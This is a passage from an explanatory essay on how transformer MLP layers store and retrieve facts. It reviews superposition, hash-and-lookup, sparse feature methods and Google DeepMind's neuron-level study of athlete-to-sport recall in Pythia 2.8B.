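# Do Transformer MLP Layers Look Up Facts Through Sparse Entity-to-Attribute Features?

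## How a transformer recalls a fact, and what a sparse decomposition would be

A language model recalls a fact when it completes a prompt with a fact that the prompt neither states nor implies. For example, a competent model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". The association between the player and the sport must therefore be stored somewhere in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and some computation must retrieve it when the name appears.

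Much of that computation happens in the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers of the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. How they do it is disputed. Studies of individual neurons found that the lookup was spread over many neurons and several layers, with little that a person could interpret. Analyses with transcoders, which are wide substitutes for MLP layers in which only a few units are active at once, produce short, interpretable paths from an entity to its attribute. The neuron studies may have missed existing structure, or the transcoders may make the computation look more orderly than it is.

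### The parts of the model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "Michael" and "Jordan" are one token each, while the name of the sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Each token position has a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A layer that receives the vector x outputs x + a + m, where a comes from attention and m from the MLP layer.

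Attention is the only part of the transformer that moves information between positions. An attention head assigns weights to the current position and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the current position. It cannot use later positions, so in the running example, what the model computes at "Jordan" cannot depend on "plays the sport of".

The MLP layer processes each position separately, computing m = D σ(Ux + b). A matrix U multiplies the incoming vector x, a list of constants b (the biases) shifts the result, a simple nonlinear function σ acts on each entry, and a second matrix D maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Each entry in the middle is a neuron, with an input vector (its row of U) and an output vector (its column of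 D). The neuron's preactivation is the dot product of its input vector with x, plus its bias. With a ReLU, the neuron fires if its preactivation is positive, and the layer adds its output vector, scaled by the preactivation, to the residual stream. In GPT-3, the vectors have 12,288 numbers, and the 96 MLP layers have just under 50,000 neurons each and contain about 116 billion of the model's 175 billion parameters (Sanderson and Sun, 2024, *How might LLMs store facts*).

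In interpretability research, which studies what a transformer computes internally, a "feature" is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream. For example, a vector with a large component along the "basketball" direction represents something related to basketball. Researchers also use "feature" to mean a unit in a learned dictionary that they hope will capture such a property.

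A space of 12,288 dimensions can have at most 12,288 exactly perpendicular directions. Allowing angles of 85 degrees raises that number past 40 billion, according to a viewer's calculation that Sanderson and Sun report. Models seem to use these extra directions through superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, or neurons, by spreading each feature over many of them. This causes interference, because features overlap slightly and partly activate each other. A single neuron also usually takes part in several unrelated features.

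### Recall in three steps

The usual account of recall draws most on Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023). *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* studied the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 queries each, all of which the model answered correctly. In the fact "Michael Jordan plays the sport of basketball", researchers call Michael Jordan the entity or subject, "plays the sport of" the relation, and basketball the attribute.

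The model first has to combine the tokens of a name. "Jordan" alone could refer to many people, so early attention heads copy information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", and that position then represents the whole name. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model that Google DeepMind studied to see how it recalls athletes' sports, the first two layers are enough for this. Turning the combined tokens into a representation of the thing they name is called detokenization.

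Early MLP layers then add attributes at that same position. Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the last name token into scores over the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and measured the share that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's list at layer 22 includes "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share rises through the layers to nearly 50%. When the researchers zeroed the early MLP layers' output at that position, ten layers at a time, the share in GPT-2 fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention instead reduced it by less than 30%. As they acknowledge, converting a middle-layer vector into vocabulary scores is only an approximation, and it is least accurate in early layers, but that inaccuracy probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

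Finally, attention heads in the upper layers carry the requested attribute to the last token of the prompt, "of", where the model must produce its answer. Blocking attention from that token to the name in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. The relation reaches the last token somewhat earlier than the entity does. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, the answer was the top-scoring token in at least one attention layer's contribution. The same was true of MLP layers at the final position in 31.3% of queries. In the vector at the name, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average, so the heads do more than forward the top-ranked attribute.

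In the same study, an attention head encoded the link from subject to attribute in its own weights in 30.2% of the cases where attention delivered the answer in GPT-2. Attention therefore stores some of the facts, and even a complete account of the MLP layers would not explain all of recall.

Later work showed that the last step is more complicated still. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) found that Pythia 2.8B produces the answer by adding up several separate contributions. Some heads respond mostly to the subject, and such a head promotes "basketball" even when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Others respond mostly to the relation and promote many sports at once, whoever the athlete is. When the prompt asks for Jordan's sport, "basketball" scores highest because both kinds of head promote it.

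The timing of the middle step has held up, but the lookup is less tidy than first described. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested 2,000 facts in each of two newer models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average, the vector at the name needs no more processing after roughly layer 5 in LLaMA and layer 8 in Qwen. No single layer does the lookup, however. The shortest sufficient routes they found ran through about six layers in LLaMA and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and often skipped layers. For about 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer, though they could not establish whether a model uses it without intervention. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers simplistic and misleading.

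### What one unit cannot do

Simple arithmetic about single neurons partly explains why a model would need several layers to look up a sport.

Sanderson and Sun build the simplest possible lookup by hand. Suppose the vector at "Jordan" has a component of 1 along a direction for the first name Michael and 1 along a direction for the surname Jordan. A neuron's input vector is the sum of those two directions, and its bias is −1. Its preactivation is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 for Michael Jordan, 0 for Michael Phelps or Alexis Jordan, and −1 for someone with neither name. A ReLU then sets all but the first case to 0, so the neuron acts as an AND gate. If its output vector is the sum of the directions for basketball, the Chicago Bulls and the number 23, the neuron stores three facts about Michael Jordan.

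Trouble starts when a second player has to share the neuron. If the incoming vector is a sum of a first-name part and a surname part, then the preactivation f is a sum as well: a contribution from the first name, one from the surname, and the bias. It follows that

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan),

because both sides add up the same four contributions and the same two biases. The four values behave like the corners of a parallelogram. Suppose the neuron fires on both real players. Then the left side is positive, so the right side is positive, and two numbers with a positive sum cannot both be zero or less. The neuron must also fire on Michael Duncan or on Tim Jordan.

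Changing the weights only moves the error about. Here are the preactivations for two choices, each with a bias of −1:

| Name | All four names contribute 1 | Michael 0, Jordan 2, Tim 2, Duncan 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 |
| Tim Duncan | 1 | 1 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | −1 |
| Tim Jordan | 1 | 3 |

The second choice stops the neuron firing on Michael Duncan, but makes it fire three times as strongly on Tim Jordan and also fire on every other Tim and every other Jordan. The minimum number of wrong firings grows with the square of the number of players. Each pair of players with different first names and surnames forces at least one, so a neuron that covers ten such players fires on at least 45 of the 90 crossed names. Most of those names belong to nobody the model has read about, so firing on them may do little harm, but it does some harm when the name belongs to someone in another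 sport, such as a baseball pitcher.

The argument assumes that the incoming vector is a sum. That is a fair description for two-token names in Pythia 2.8B, since Google DeepMind could replace the first two layers with the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector with a modest loss of accuracy. Real models rescale the vector before each MLP layer, so the equality is approximate. It also applies only to the preactivations. The ReLU's outputs don't have to satisfy it, which is why an MLP layer can look up facts.

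One of the two ways to keep a unit from misfiring is to have it respond to a single entity, as the hand-built neuron above does. The model then can't use superposition to represent more entities than it has neurons. GPT-3 has roughly 4.7 million neurons, which is plenty for athletes but seems too few to cover every person, place, film and set phrase in its training text.

The model can also add an intermediate step before the unit. Suppose earlier layers turn each full name into a code of length 1, and the dot product of any two names' codes is between −0.1 and 0.1, even when the names share a token. Suppose also that a basketball unit's input vector is the sum of the codes for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and its bias is −0.5. On either player, its preactivation is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. On Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan, it is at most 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.3. The four names no longer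 form a parallelogram, because the code for a full name is no longer the sum of codes for its parts. Google DeepMind calls this hash and lookup, after the computing technique of scrambling an entry into a nearly unique code and storing the entry under that code. The scrambling is the easier half, since even an MLP layer with random weights should be decent at it, and the knowledge is in the lookup.

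### Three candidate pictures

*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) describes the most legible way a model could recall a fact. The model would have a feature for Michael Jordan that activates when his name appears, with outgoing weights that point to "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". Activating the entity feature would be enough to recall these attributes, so this entity-to-attribute path is about as short as an explanation can be.

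Beckmann anticipates the objection from superposition, that features rarely coincide with neurons, and replies that the output matrix still maps a direction spread over many neurons to a definite result. This is true because the output matrix is linear. However, the AND of "Michael" and "Jordan" has to come from the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately. Beckmann leaves open how the layer computes a Michael Jordan feature that is spread over many neurons.

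Recall about some popular entities may depend on a single neuron. For each of 200 popular entities, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for one neuron that responds steadily to that entity. For 131 of them, reversing the sign of the neuron's activation damaged recall about that entity without disrupting the model generally. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tried, and the entities were chosen for being famous, so the result is little evidence about how models recall facts about obscure ones.

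The lookup could instead be a table spread over many neurons, none of them dedicated to a single athlete. In one version, each neuron fires for a few dozen athletes and misfires on many crossed names. Each athlete activates a different set of neurons, and when the layer adds up their outputs, the correct sport accumulates while the errors mostly cancel. Another version is hash and lookup, with codes in between. In all of these versions, the table can work well without any part that means "Michael Jordan". There is little reason for such a part to exist for memorised facts, since knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help with George Brett's.

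The remaining picture places the facts in the entity vectors instead of the MLP layer. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an entity's vector is a superposition of its attributes, one for each relation, and that the MLP layer only selects the attribute for the relation being queried. The paper proves that a one-layer transformer can recall R attributes for each of N entities this way with vectors of 6R log N + 1 numbers, so a thousandfold increase in entities adds only a fixed amount per relation. Small models trained on random facts learned this arrangement. When the researchers froze such a model and gave its entities new vectors that encoded new facts, the old MLP layer read out many of them correctly without further training, which it could not have done if it had stored the original facts as a table.

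For full-sized language models, their evidence is only correlational, and it also points to an earlier step. A simple linear readout recovers people's attributes from the vector at the last name token with a score of 0.44 at the input and 0.69 at the best layer, where 1 would mean that the right answer always ranked first. The layers in between have evidently added information about the attributes. In the running example, an MLP layer at "Jordan" cannot select by relation, because the relation has not yet appeared. For a name of several tokens, then, the selector picture describes how later positions might use an enriched vector, but does not explain how information about basketball got into it.

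### Four questions in one

Asking whether the lookup "decomposes" into sparse features combines four questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

Very few transcoder features are active on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the Anthropic paper behind many of the readable paths, reports on the order of a hundred active features per token position, from dictionaries of between 300,000 and 10 million features in the smaller of its two models. The count is low partly because the training procedure penalises activity.

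A model may use only a few links on each prompt even if the whole table of entities needs many. The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt shows only the links that mattered for that prompt and leaves out every inactive feature, along with its links, which an analysis across all prompts has to include. Ameisen and colleagues found that the weights between features, taken over all prompts at once, are often harder to interpret than the graph for any one prompt, because of interference between features that seldom occur together.

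A sparse representation does not imply a sparse computation. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with sparse autoencoders, dictionaries that rewrite a vector as a combination of a few features. Suppose one autoencoder is trained on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output, with 32 features active in each. Both descriptions are sparse, but a single token may still involve 32 × 32 = 1,024 links between them, and ordinary training does nothing to keep that number down. A "plays basketball" feature in the output could depend a little on every active input feature. When Farnik and colleagues added a penalty on the links, many fewer remained strong, and accuracy fell slightly. They could thin the links much further in a trained model than in the same network with random weights, so some of the sparsity does seem to have been learned by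 the model.

Sparsity makes a unit easy to inspect, but it doesn't guarantee that a person can interpret it. A unit may fire rarely and have only three strong links, yet respond to names with nothing in common, as a unit in a hashed table well might.

Readable paths don't establish that a sparse description follows the same steps as the model. For any MLP layer and any list of two-token names, we could build a substitute with one AND neuron per name, each outputting the vector that the original layer produces for its name. The substitute would match the layer on the entire list, with one clearly labeled active unit per name, whether the original kept a neuron for every player or spread them all across ten thousand neurons. Ameisen and colleagues correct their substitute for a given prompt until its outputs equal the original's exactly, but they note that this does not guarantee the same mechanism.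 They test for a shared mechanism, which they call mechanistic faithfulness, by disturbing both models in the same way and comparing how each responds.

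## The athlete-to-sport experiments on individual neurons

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) tried to trace neuron by neuron how a model looks up an athlete's sport, hoping to learn how MLP layers compute in superposition. They chose factual recall because they expected models to store facts in superposition. There is always another fact to learn, so training rewards compression. Facts about different people also rarely interfere, since a model doesn't need both Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token. Finally, recalling a fact about a person requires detokenization, which earlier work had linked to superposition.

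The team published five posts in December 2023. They located the lookup well, but mostly failed to explain it.

### From a language model to five MLP layers

Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model the team found that could do the task competently for many athletes. They took a large list of athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. Each prompt began with an example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by the athlete in question. Without an example, the model gave a lot of probability to words like "his" and "her", and an example about golf favours none of the three possible answers.

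Google DeepMind acknowledge that the filter introduces some bias. If the model knew nothing about 1,000 athletes and guessed among the three sports, it would be right about 333 times, and those athletes would look like ones it remembered. The 50% threshold makes this error less likely.

The team then worked backwards from the answer. They ran the prompt for Tim Duncan but replaced one component's output at the last token with its output from a run on an athlete in another sport, such as the baseball player George Brett. They passed the replacement only to the model's final scoring step. If the score for "basketball" fell relative to "baseball", that component had contributed directly to the right answer.

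Only a few components mattered much, and the attention heads among them mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important was head 20 in layer 16, or L16H20 (Pythia's 32 layers run from 0 to 31). It affected the answer directly, and several of the other important heads got much of their information from what L16H20 had written at the name.

A head that always attends to the same place acts as a fixed linear map. The team could therefore combine L16H20's weights with the model's output vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football" to get a linear probe, a set of three directions that score any residual stream vector for each sport. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but this one came from the model's weights, so it was harder to overfit and needed no athletes set aside for training.

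Once the team had the probe, they could remove everything the lookup didn't need. They mostly used mean ablation, which replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, so it no longer carries information about the particular athlete. The table gives the accuracy after each simplification.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything (100% because of the filter) | 100% |
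| Probe in place of everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Probe applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Name alone as prompt, no attention from layer 2 on, probe after layer 15 | 94% |
| The same, with the probe after layer 6 | 85% |
| The same, with MLP 1 also averaged out | 81% |
| Two-token names only, with the name as a sum of two vectors | 86% |

The last figure comes from a different set of athletes, so it isn't an improvement on the 81%. For two-token names, the team also froze the attention patterns in the first two layers. In Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel within each layer, so MLP 0 receives only the token's own embedding and acts as a second embedding table. With attention frozen, the input to layer 2 is the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. The same name has a different vector in each role, so the model can distinguish "Duncan" as a first name from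 "Duncan" as a surname.

The team called the result their effective model. It takes the sum of two name vectors, passes it through MLPs 2 to 6, and produces three scores. They extracted it from Pythia instead of training it for this task, so explaining how it works would largely explain how Pythia recalls these sports.

The team stopped at layer 6 partly for convenience. Almost any layer from 4 to 15 would have worked, because accuracy rises fairly continuously, with diminishing returns after about layer 5. MLPs 8, 11 and 13 still have strong effects on the answer, and the team guesses that they amplify information about the sport that earlier layers have already produced.

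The circuit's accuracy fell to 0% when *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) replaced the components outside it with their values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, instead of with averages. These values add information about the wrong sport, which is much more disruptive than removing information, and the paper accepts that the result doesn't negate the original hypothesis about where recall happens. But the result does suggest that the rest of the model, taken together, can outweigh these five layers.

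### One step, many AND gates

The simplest explanation the team could think of that still involved a lot of superposition was single-step detokenization, in which each neuron computes an AND on the tokens of a name and directly outputs every fact the model has stored about that person. This spreads the table over many neurons, where each neuron covers many athletes and the errors mostly cancel.

This makes three predictions. The neurons read the name directly, so the five MLP layers should work independently of each other. The AND is the same whatever the question, so the same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. The neurons that write the sport should also be the ones that compute the AND.

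To test the first prediction, Google DeepMind cut the path between each pair of MLP layers. For example, they replaced MLP 2's output with its average in the input to MLP 4, but left it unchanged for the attention heads that read off the sport. This affects only what one MLP layer passes to another. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut paths that start at MLP 2. The damage was clearer in the model's loss than in its accuracy, as expected when many components contribute to one answer and no single cut is enough to change it.

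This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because MLP 2 might do something trivial. For example, if it always doubled the surname's vector, later layers would have adapted to the doubled vector during training. Cutting the path would then disrupt them, even though no meaningful intermediate result passed along it.

The second test covered only Michael Jordan, because the Google DeepMind team had trouble collecting other facts that the model knew about many athletes. They found nine facts that it knew about him, listed in a footnote: his sport, the state where he went to college, the year the NBA drafted him, his team, his league, the team he owned, his film *Space Jam*, his Olympic year and his shirt number. They then replaced the activation of each neuron in MLPs 2 to 6 at the "Jordan" token with its average, one neuron at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each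 correct answer changed. Each of the five layers has about 10,000 neurons, so each fact has a list of about 50,000 effects. If the same neurons were used for every fact, these lists would be strongly correlated.

The correlations were very low. Of the 36 pairs, only the draft year (1984) and the Olympic year (1992) were moderately correlated, perhaps just because both answers are years. Even playing basketball and playing in the NBA shared few important neurons, which is surprising under almost any theory of how models recall facts.

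The low correlations also count against the idea that recall of all nine facts depends on a single Michael Jordan feature. If it did, even with the feature spread over hundreds of neurons, each neuron that contributed to it should affect all nine facts in roughly the same proportions. The correlations don't rule the idea out, because each neuron also has effects unrelated to Jordan, and these could hide the shared pattern. The team itself worried that other parts of the model might compensate when a neuron is removed, which would make the effects of single neurons hard to interpret.

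The third test asks which neurons actually compute the AND. It uses a quantity that the team call the non-linear excess. Let A mean that the first name is Michael, let B mean that the surname is Jordan, and let E be a neuron's average activation over the names that fit a description. Then

excess = E(A and B) − E(not A, B) − E(A, not B) + E(neither).

The excess is zero for a quantity that is the sum of a first-name part and a surname part, for the same reason that the four names form a parallelogram. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for an AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for an OR.

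The excess is most useful when measured both before and after a neuron's nonlinearity, because comparing the two values helps distinguish a neuron that computes an AND from one that only passes on an AND computed earlier. The hand-built AND neuron from earlier has a preactivation of 1 on Michael Jordan, 0 on other Michaels and other Jordans, and −1 on everyone else. Its excess before the ReLU is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the excess afterwards is 1. A neuron in a later layer might instead respond to a finished code for Michael Jordan, with a preactivation of 2 on him and 0 on everyone else. Its excess is 2 both before and after the ReLU.

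Pythia uses the GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU, but the same logic applies. The team pooled about 100 first names and 100 surnames from their two-token athletes and ran all roughly 10,000 combinations. For each athlete, they took the neurons whose excess rose across the GELU, multiplied each rise by how strongly the neuron's output feeds L16H20's sport directions, and added up the results. They then divided the sum by the total excess that reached the probe through that head. If single-step detokenization were right, this ratio should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%.

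For a typical athlete, less than a quarter of what distinguishes the full name from its two halves comes from neurons that compute the AND and write directly to the head. The rest seems to come from neurons that build on ANDs computed earlier. The team consider this strong evidence against single-step detokenization, but they are wary of the experiment because it takes "the difference of difference of differences" and involves many subjective choices. For example, they treated a negative excess before the GELU as zero, which could miss neurons that use the GELU's slightly negative region to compute an AND. Their attempts to allow for this did not bring the ratio close to 1.

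Together, the tests make the strong version of the hypothesis very unlikely. They don't rule out a weaker version in which some neurons compute ANDs on names but each outputs only a few of the facts about a person.

### Hash and lookup

The evidence for intermediate steps led the team to propose "hash and lookup", in which early layers turn each name into a nearly unique code and later layers map the codes to attributes. This explains why a model would use several layers in sequence, and it allows different neurons to look up different facts. A "plays basketball" neuron and a "plays in Chicago" neuron could both take the same code for Michael Jordan as input.

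The team did not expect the strong form to be true. A pure hash does not depend on which names matter, and a few more steps of training would probably adapt it to names the model often reads. But the strong form makes clear predictions, and the team hoped to learn something from testing them.

Under pure hashing, the codes for two baseball players have nothing in common, so a probe trained on some athletes' codes could not predict the sport of other athletes better than chance. Google DeepMind trained a new probe on the residual stream after each layer of the effective model, using 80% of the names, and tested it on the other 20%. Accuracy rose fairly smoothly across the layers, whereas under pure hashing it would have stayed at chance through the hashing layers and then jumped. It rose more sharply between layers 4 and 5, which could mean that layer 5 specialises somewhat in lookup.

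Probe accuracy was about 50% before the first of the five layers, compared with 33% by chance. Some names contain a token that identifies the sport. In a later analysis of similar prompts, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers suspected that a model associated tennis with "Serena" alone. Hashing and lookup would matter mainly for athletes whose names lack such a token, and the rise in probe accuracy doesn't distinguish these athletes from the others.

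Pure hashing should also treat known and unknown names alike. The team combined every first name in their list with every surname, separated the real athletes from the invented ones, and compared the size of the MLP layers' outputs. The outputs were noticeably larger for known names, even in MLP 1, which comes before the effective model's five layers. MLP 1 seems to help the later heads distinguish athletes' names from other names, but not identify the athlete's sport. Some invented names will belong to real people, but after spot checks the team didn't think there were enough to matter.

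The size difference is weaker evidence than the probes. An efficient hash might handle common names specially, so known names could look different even if the layer used no knowledge about the people. Still, the strong form requires the early layers to ignore meaning entirely, and neither result fits that.

The remaining prediction did better. A hash has to break up the sum of first name and surname, so that Michael Jordan's code says nothing about Michael Duncan's. The team took two known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and averaged an MLP layer's outputs on them. They swapped the surnames and averaged the outputs on Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the layer were linear, the two averages would be identical. To interpret the distance between them, the team divided it by the distance obtained with arbitrary unknown names C′ and D′ in place of the swapped names C and D:

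|MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C) − MLP(D)| ÷ |MLP(A) + MLP(B) − MLP(C′) − MLP(D′)|.

A value of 0 means the linear structure is intact, and a value near 1 means it is gone, with Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan no closer to the real players than random names are.

Most layers scored between 60% and 70%, with MLP 2 somewhat lower. The residual stream changes more slowly, because each layer's output is added to what was already there. Its score rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6.

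Any nonlinear layer breaks linear structure to some extent, so the team also tested MLP layers with shuffled weights and biases. These scored only 20% to 40%, so training seems to have made the original layers better at separating full names from their parts. Starting from pairs of unknown names instead of known ones made no significant difference. This fits hashing well, since a hash should work on any name.

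These results are at most weak evidence for hashing over the alternatives. Any mechanism that gives Michael Jordan and Michael Duncan different sports, including the single-step mechanism the team had just rejected, must at some point do more than add the effects of the first and last names. The test shows that the layers do something hashing requires, but not that hashing is their main function.

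It does suggest caution about features that represent combinations. Dictionary studies often report features such as "the word 'the' in a mathematical text". If a model represents both "the" and "mathematical text" as directions, the next MLP layer will partly represent their combination just because it is nonlinear, whether or not anything later uses it. By the same reasoning, finding a direction for Michael Jordan in the middle of the lookup wouldn't show that the model uses it to look up his sport.

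### A neuron for baseball

Although the lookup as a whole was diffuse, a few individual neurons were meaningful. The most notable was neuron 6045 in layer 5, or L5N6045, which tends to be more active on baseball players than on other athletes. If we used its activation to rank a randomly chosen baseball player against a randomly chosen athlete from another sport, the baseball player would come out higher 89.3% of the time. (This is its ROC AUC, a measure for which 50% is chance.)

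The model also uses the neuron's output, which raises the score for baseball through L16H20 and lowers the score for football. When Google DeepMind replaced the neuron's activation with its average over all athletes, the full model's loss on baseball players rose from 0.167 to 0.284. Setting the activation to zero raised the loss to 0.559. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 85%, 75% and 57% for the right answer. This one neuron out of 50,000 noticeably affects the model's predictions for baseball players, but the model still usually predicts the right sport without it.

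There is good evidence that the neuron amplifies a signal that earlier layers had already produced, rather than looking up the sport. Its input vector has a cosine similarity of 0.456 with its own output vector and 0.22 with the direction that L16H20 reads as baseball. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero. So the neuron responds partly to the same kind of information that it writes.

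But amplification in those directions doesn't account for most of the neuron's performance. The team removed the components of its input vector along three directions: the neuron's own output, baseball, and baseball relative to the other sports. The AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%. The remaining performance could come from looking up the names or from responding to an earlier baseball signal in some other direction, and this test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

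Outside this task, the neuron also responds to things other than baseball. On news articles, it was active in contexts like baseball and, to some extent, for other sports such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it was also active on "External" in "External Links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team did not investigate these cases in detail. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post suggested an explanation for "goal". The word "goalkeeping" shows that the football is soccer, and a neuron that suppresses American football might well respond to that. For "External", the team suggested that the text might have come from articles about baseball, though they couldn't easily tell which article.

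Even on the most favorable interpretation, L5N6045 represents an attribute rather than an entity. It could be the last step in a short path from an athlete to baseball, but we can't infer from it whether the path has an interpretable first step.

### Why the partial version survives

After these tests, the team fell back on a partial version of hash and lookup. In this version, the early layers mostly scramble names, but their outputs also contain some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. The evidence broadly fits this, but so would many other results. A smooth rise in probe accuracy is compatible with partial hashing, and a sudden jump would have supported it even more. Larger outputs for known names also fit if the scrambling is only partial. The hypothesis includes no estimate of how much of the work is hashing, so no amount of early sport information would refute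 it.

It also makes very similar predictions to a rival explanation, in which the early layers gradually build up a "plays baseball" signal shared by all baseball players, and neurons such as L5N6045 just boost it. To tell the two apart, one would have to show that later neurons depend on information specific to one athlete. One member of the team was at first excited about an experiment that seemed to show this.

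The team took the residual stream vector for each athlete and removed the part that lay in the span of all the other athletes' vectors. There were about 1,500 others, so this removed about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. What remained of Michael Jordan's vector, for example, should have been unique to him. They then applied the baseball neuron to these remainders. Its AUC was about 60%, well below its usual score but significantly above chance. The neuron seemed to detect baseball players from information that no other athlete shared, as one would expect from a lookup table.

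The flaw is that removing the other athletes' vectors doesn't necessarily remove what they have in common. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same "is baseball" direction plus a lot of random noise. None of the 1,500 vectors points exactly along the shared direction, and the space they span may not fully contain it. Each remainder then still contains some of the shared direction, and the neuron can detect it even if it encodes nothing about individual athletes. Both hypotheses therefore predict a score above chance. Google DeepMind published the experiment anyway, to show how such a result can mislead.

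Roger Dearnaley, a reader of the first post, suggested retraining the five layers on the same athletes with one athlete's sport changed, penalising changes to the weights, and seeing which weights moved. Repeating this for many athletes should show how widely each fact is spread. Nanda replied that this kind of optimisation can't distinguish changing the stored fact from adding a new one in another layer that cancels it out.

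### The multi-token embedding

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the early MLP layers act as what they call a multi-token embedding. A model begins by looking up a vector for each token in a table, which has no internal mechanism to explain. They propose treating the early layers as a similar table, with entries for names and phrases of several tokens, such as "Michael Jordan" and "Queen Elizabeth II". The entries have interpretable structure, since a linear probe can read off the sport, but the process that produces them may not be interpretable.

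They can't rule out more interpretable structure inside the layers, but they guess there isn't much. Learning a table of unrelated facts creates little pressure to form meaningful intermediate steps, an argument the fourth post develops with toy models. They advise treating the lookup as a black box and studying how later layers use the attributes. They think this would lose little, because most of the computation relevant to safety probably happens in the middle and late layers.

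In the fifth post, the team tested the broader idea that early layers in general process only the last few tokens. They compared the vectors produced from full texts in Pythia's training data with those produced from only the last few tokens of each text. In the early layers, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 but often below 0.95, so even these layers depend somewhat on distant context. The dependence was strongest for punctuation and words such as "and". The team note that this result neither confirms nor refutes the multi-token embedding, since early layers could do other work alongside the lookup.

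The case for giving up on understanding how the layers work internally is weaker than the case for where the lookup happens. The main problem, which the team raise themselves, is that they studied too few facts. They used 1,500 facts to study five layers with about 10,000 neurons each, which is more than 30 neurons per fact. They guess that Pythia 2.8B knows over 50,000 facts, so most of what a given neuron does is not covered by their data. A neuron that looks like noise on athletes could be orderly on facts that nobody tested.

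They also studied only one type of fact, and they picked it partly because an athlete's name gives few hints about the sport, so they didn't expect useful intermediate steps. Recall could work differently for facts with more structure, or when it chains several facts together. The team tested only two hypotheses in detail, out of a large space of possible mechanisms, and they describe both as fairly idiosyncratic to Nanda's intuitions. On the other hand, the project took between six and seven full-time person-months, so the team would have had a good chance of finding a simple structure for this task if the neurons had contained one.

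The researchers had not tried sparse autoencoders, which were only just becoming popular when they did most of the work. They thought a very wide one might well find an "is Michael Jordan" feature, but doubted that this would explain the lookup, because if the feature is spread over many neurons, we would still need to understand all of them to know how the layer computes it. A commenter, LawrenceC, agreed that a wide enough autoencoder would probably recover a feature for someone as well known as Michael Jordan. He or she was less hopeful about one-off strings that a model has memorised verbatim, and noted that in the worst case hash and lookup leaves no interesting features to recover.

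About a year later, Nanda reviewed the project and called its results fairly negative. Nanda still thought the work on locating the circuit was good, and one of the most trustworthy studies of factual recall, while admitting to bias. But Nanda said the project had taken too long and few others had built on it. Nanda concluded that reverse-engineering the neurons directly was "cursed" and that researchers should pursue other approaches to interpretability, such as transcoders. Wiblin, introducing a later interview, reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious vision for this kind of research is probably dead.

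## Other studies of neurons and weights

Google DeepMind's athlete study found a diffuse lookup in which only a few neurons, such as the one for baseball, were individually meaningful. Other work on neurons is mostly consistent with this. Models seem to detect names and phrases with several neurons at once, each of which also responds to unrelated text. The neurons with a clear meaning tend to represent an attribute or a type of answer instead. In 2026, researchers found that a few hundred neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a task, which is compatible with a diffuse lookup even though it sounds like evidence against one.

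### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that an MLP layer works like a lookup table, with each neuron's input vector as a key and its output vector as a value. (Geva also led the 2023 study behind the three-step account of recall.) These are only new names for the parts of an MLP layer, so they fit any such layer, even one with random weights. Evidence is still needed to show whether the keys and values mean anything.

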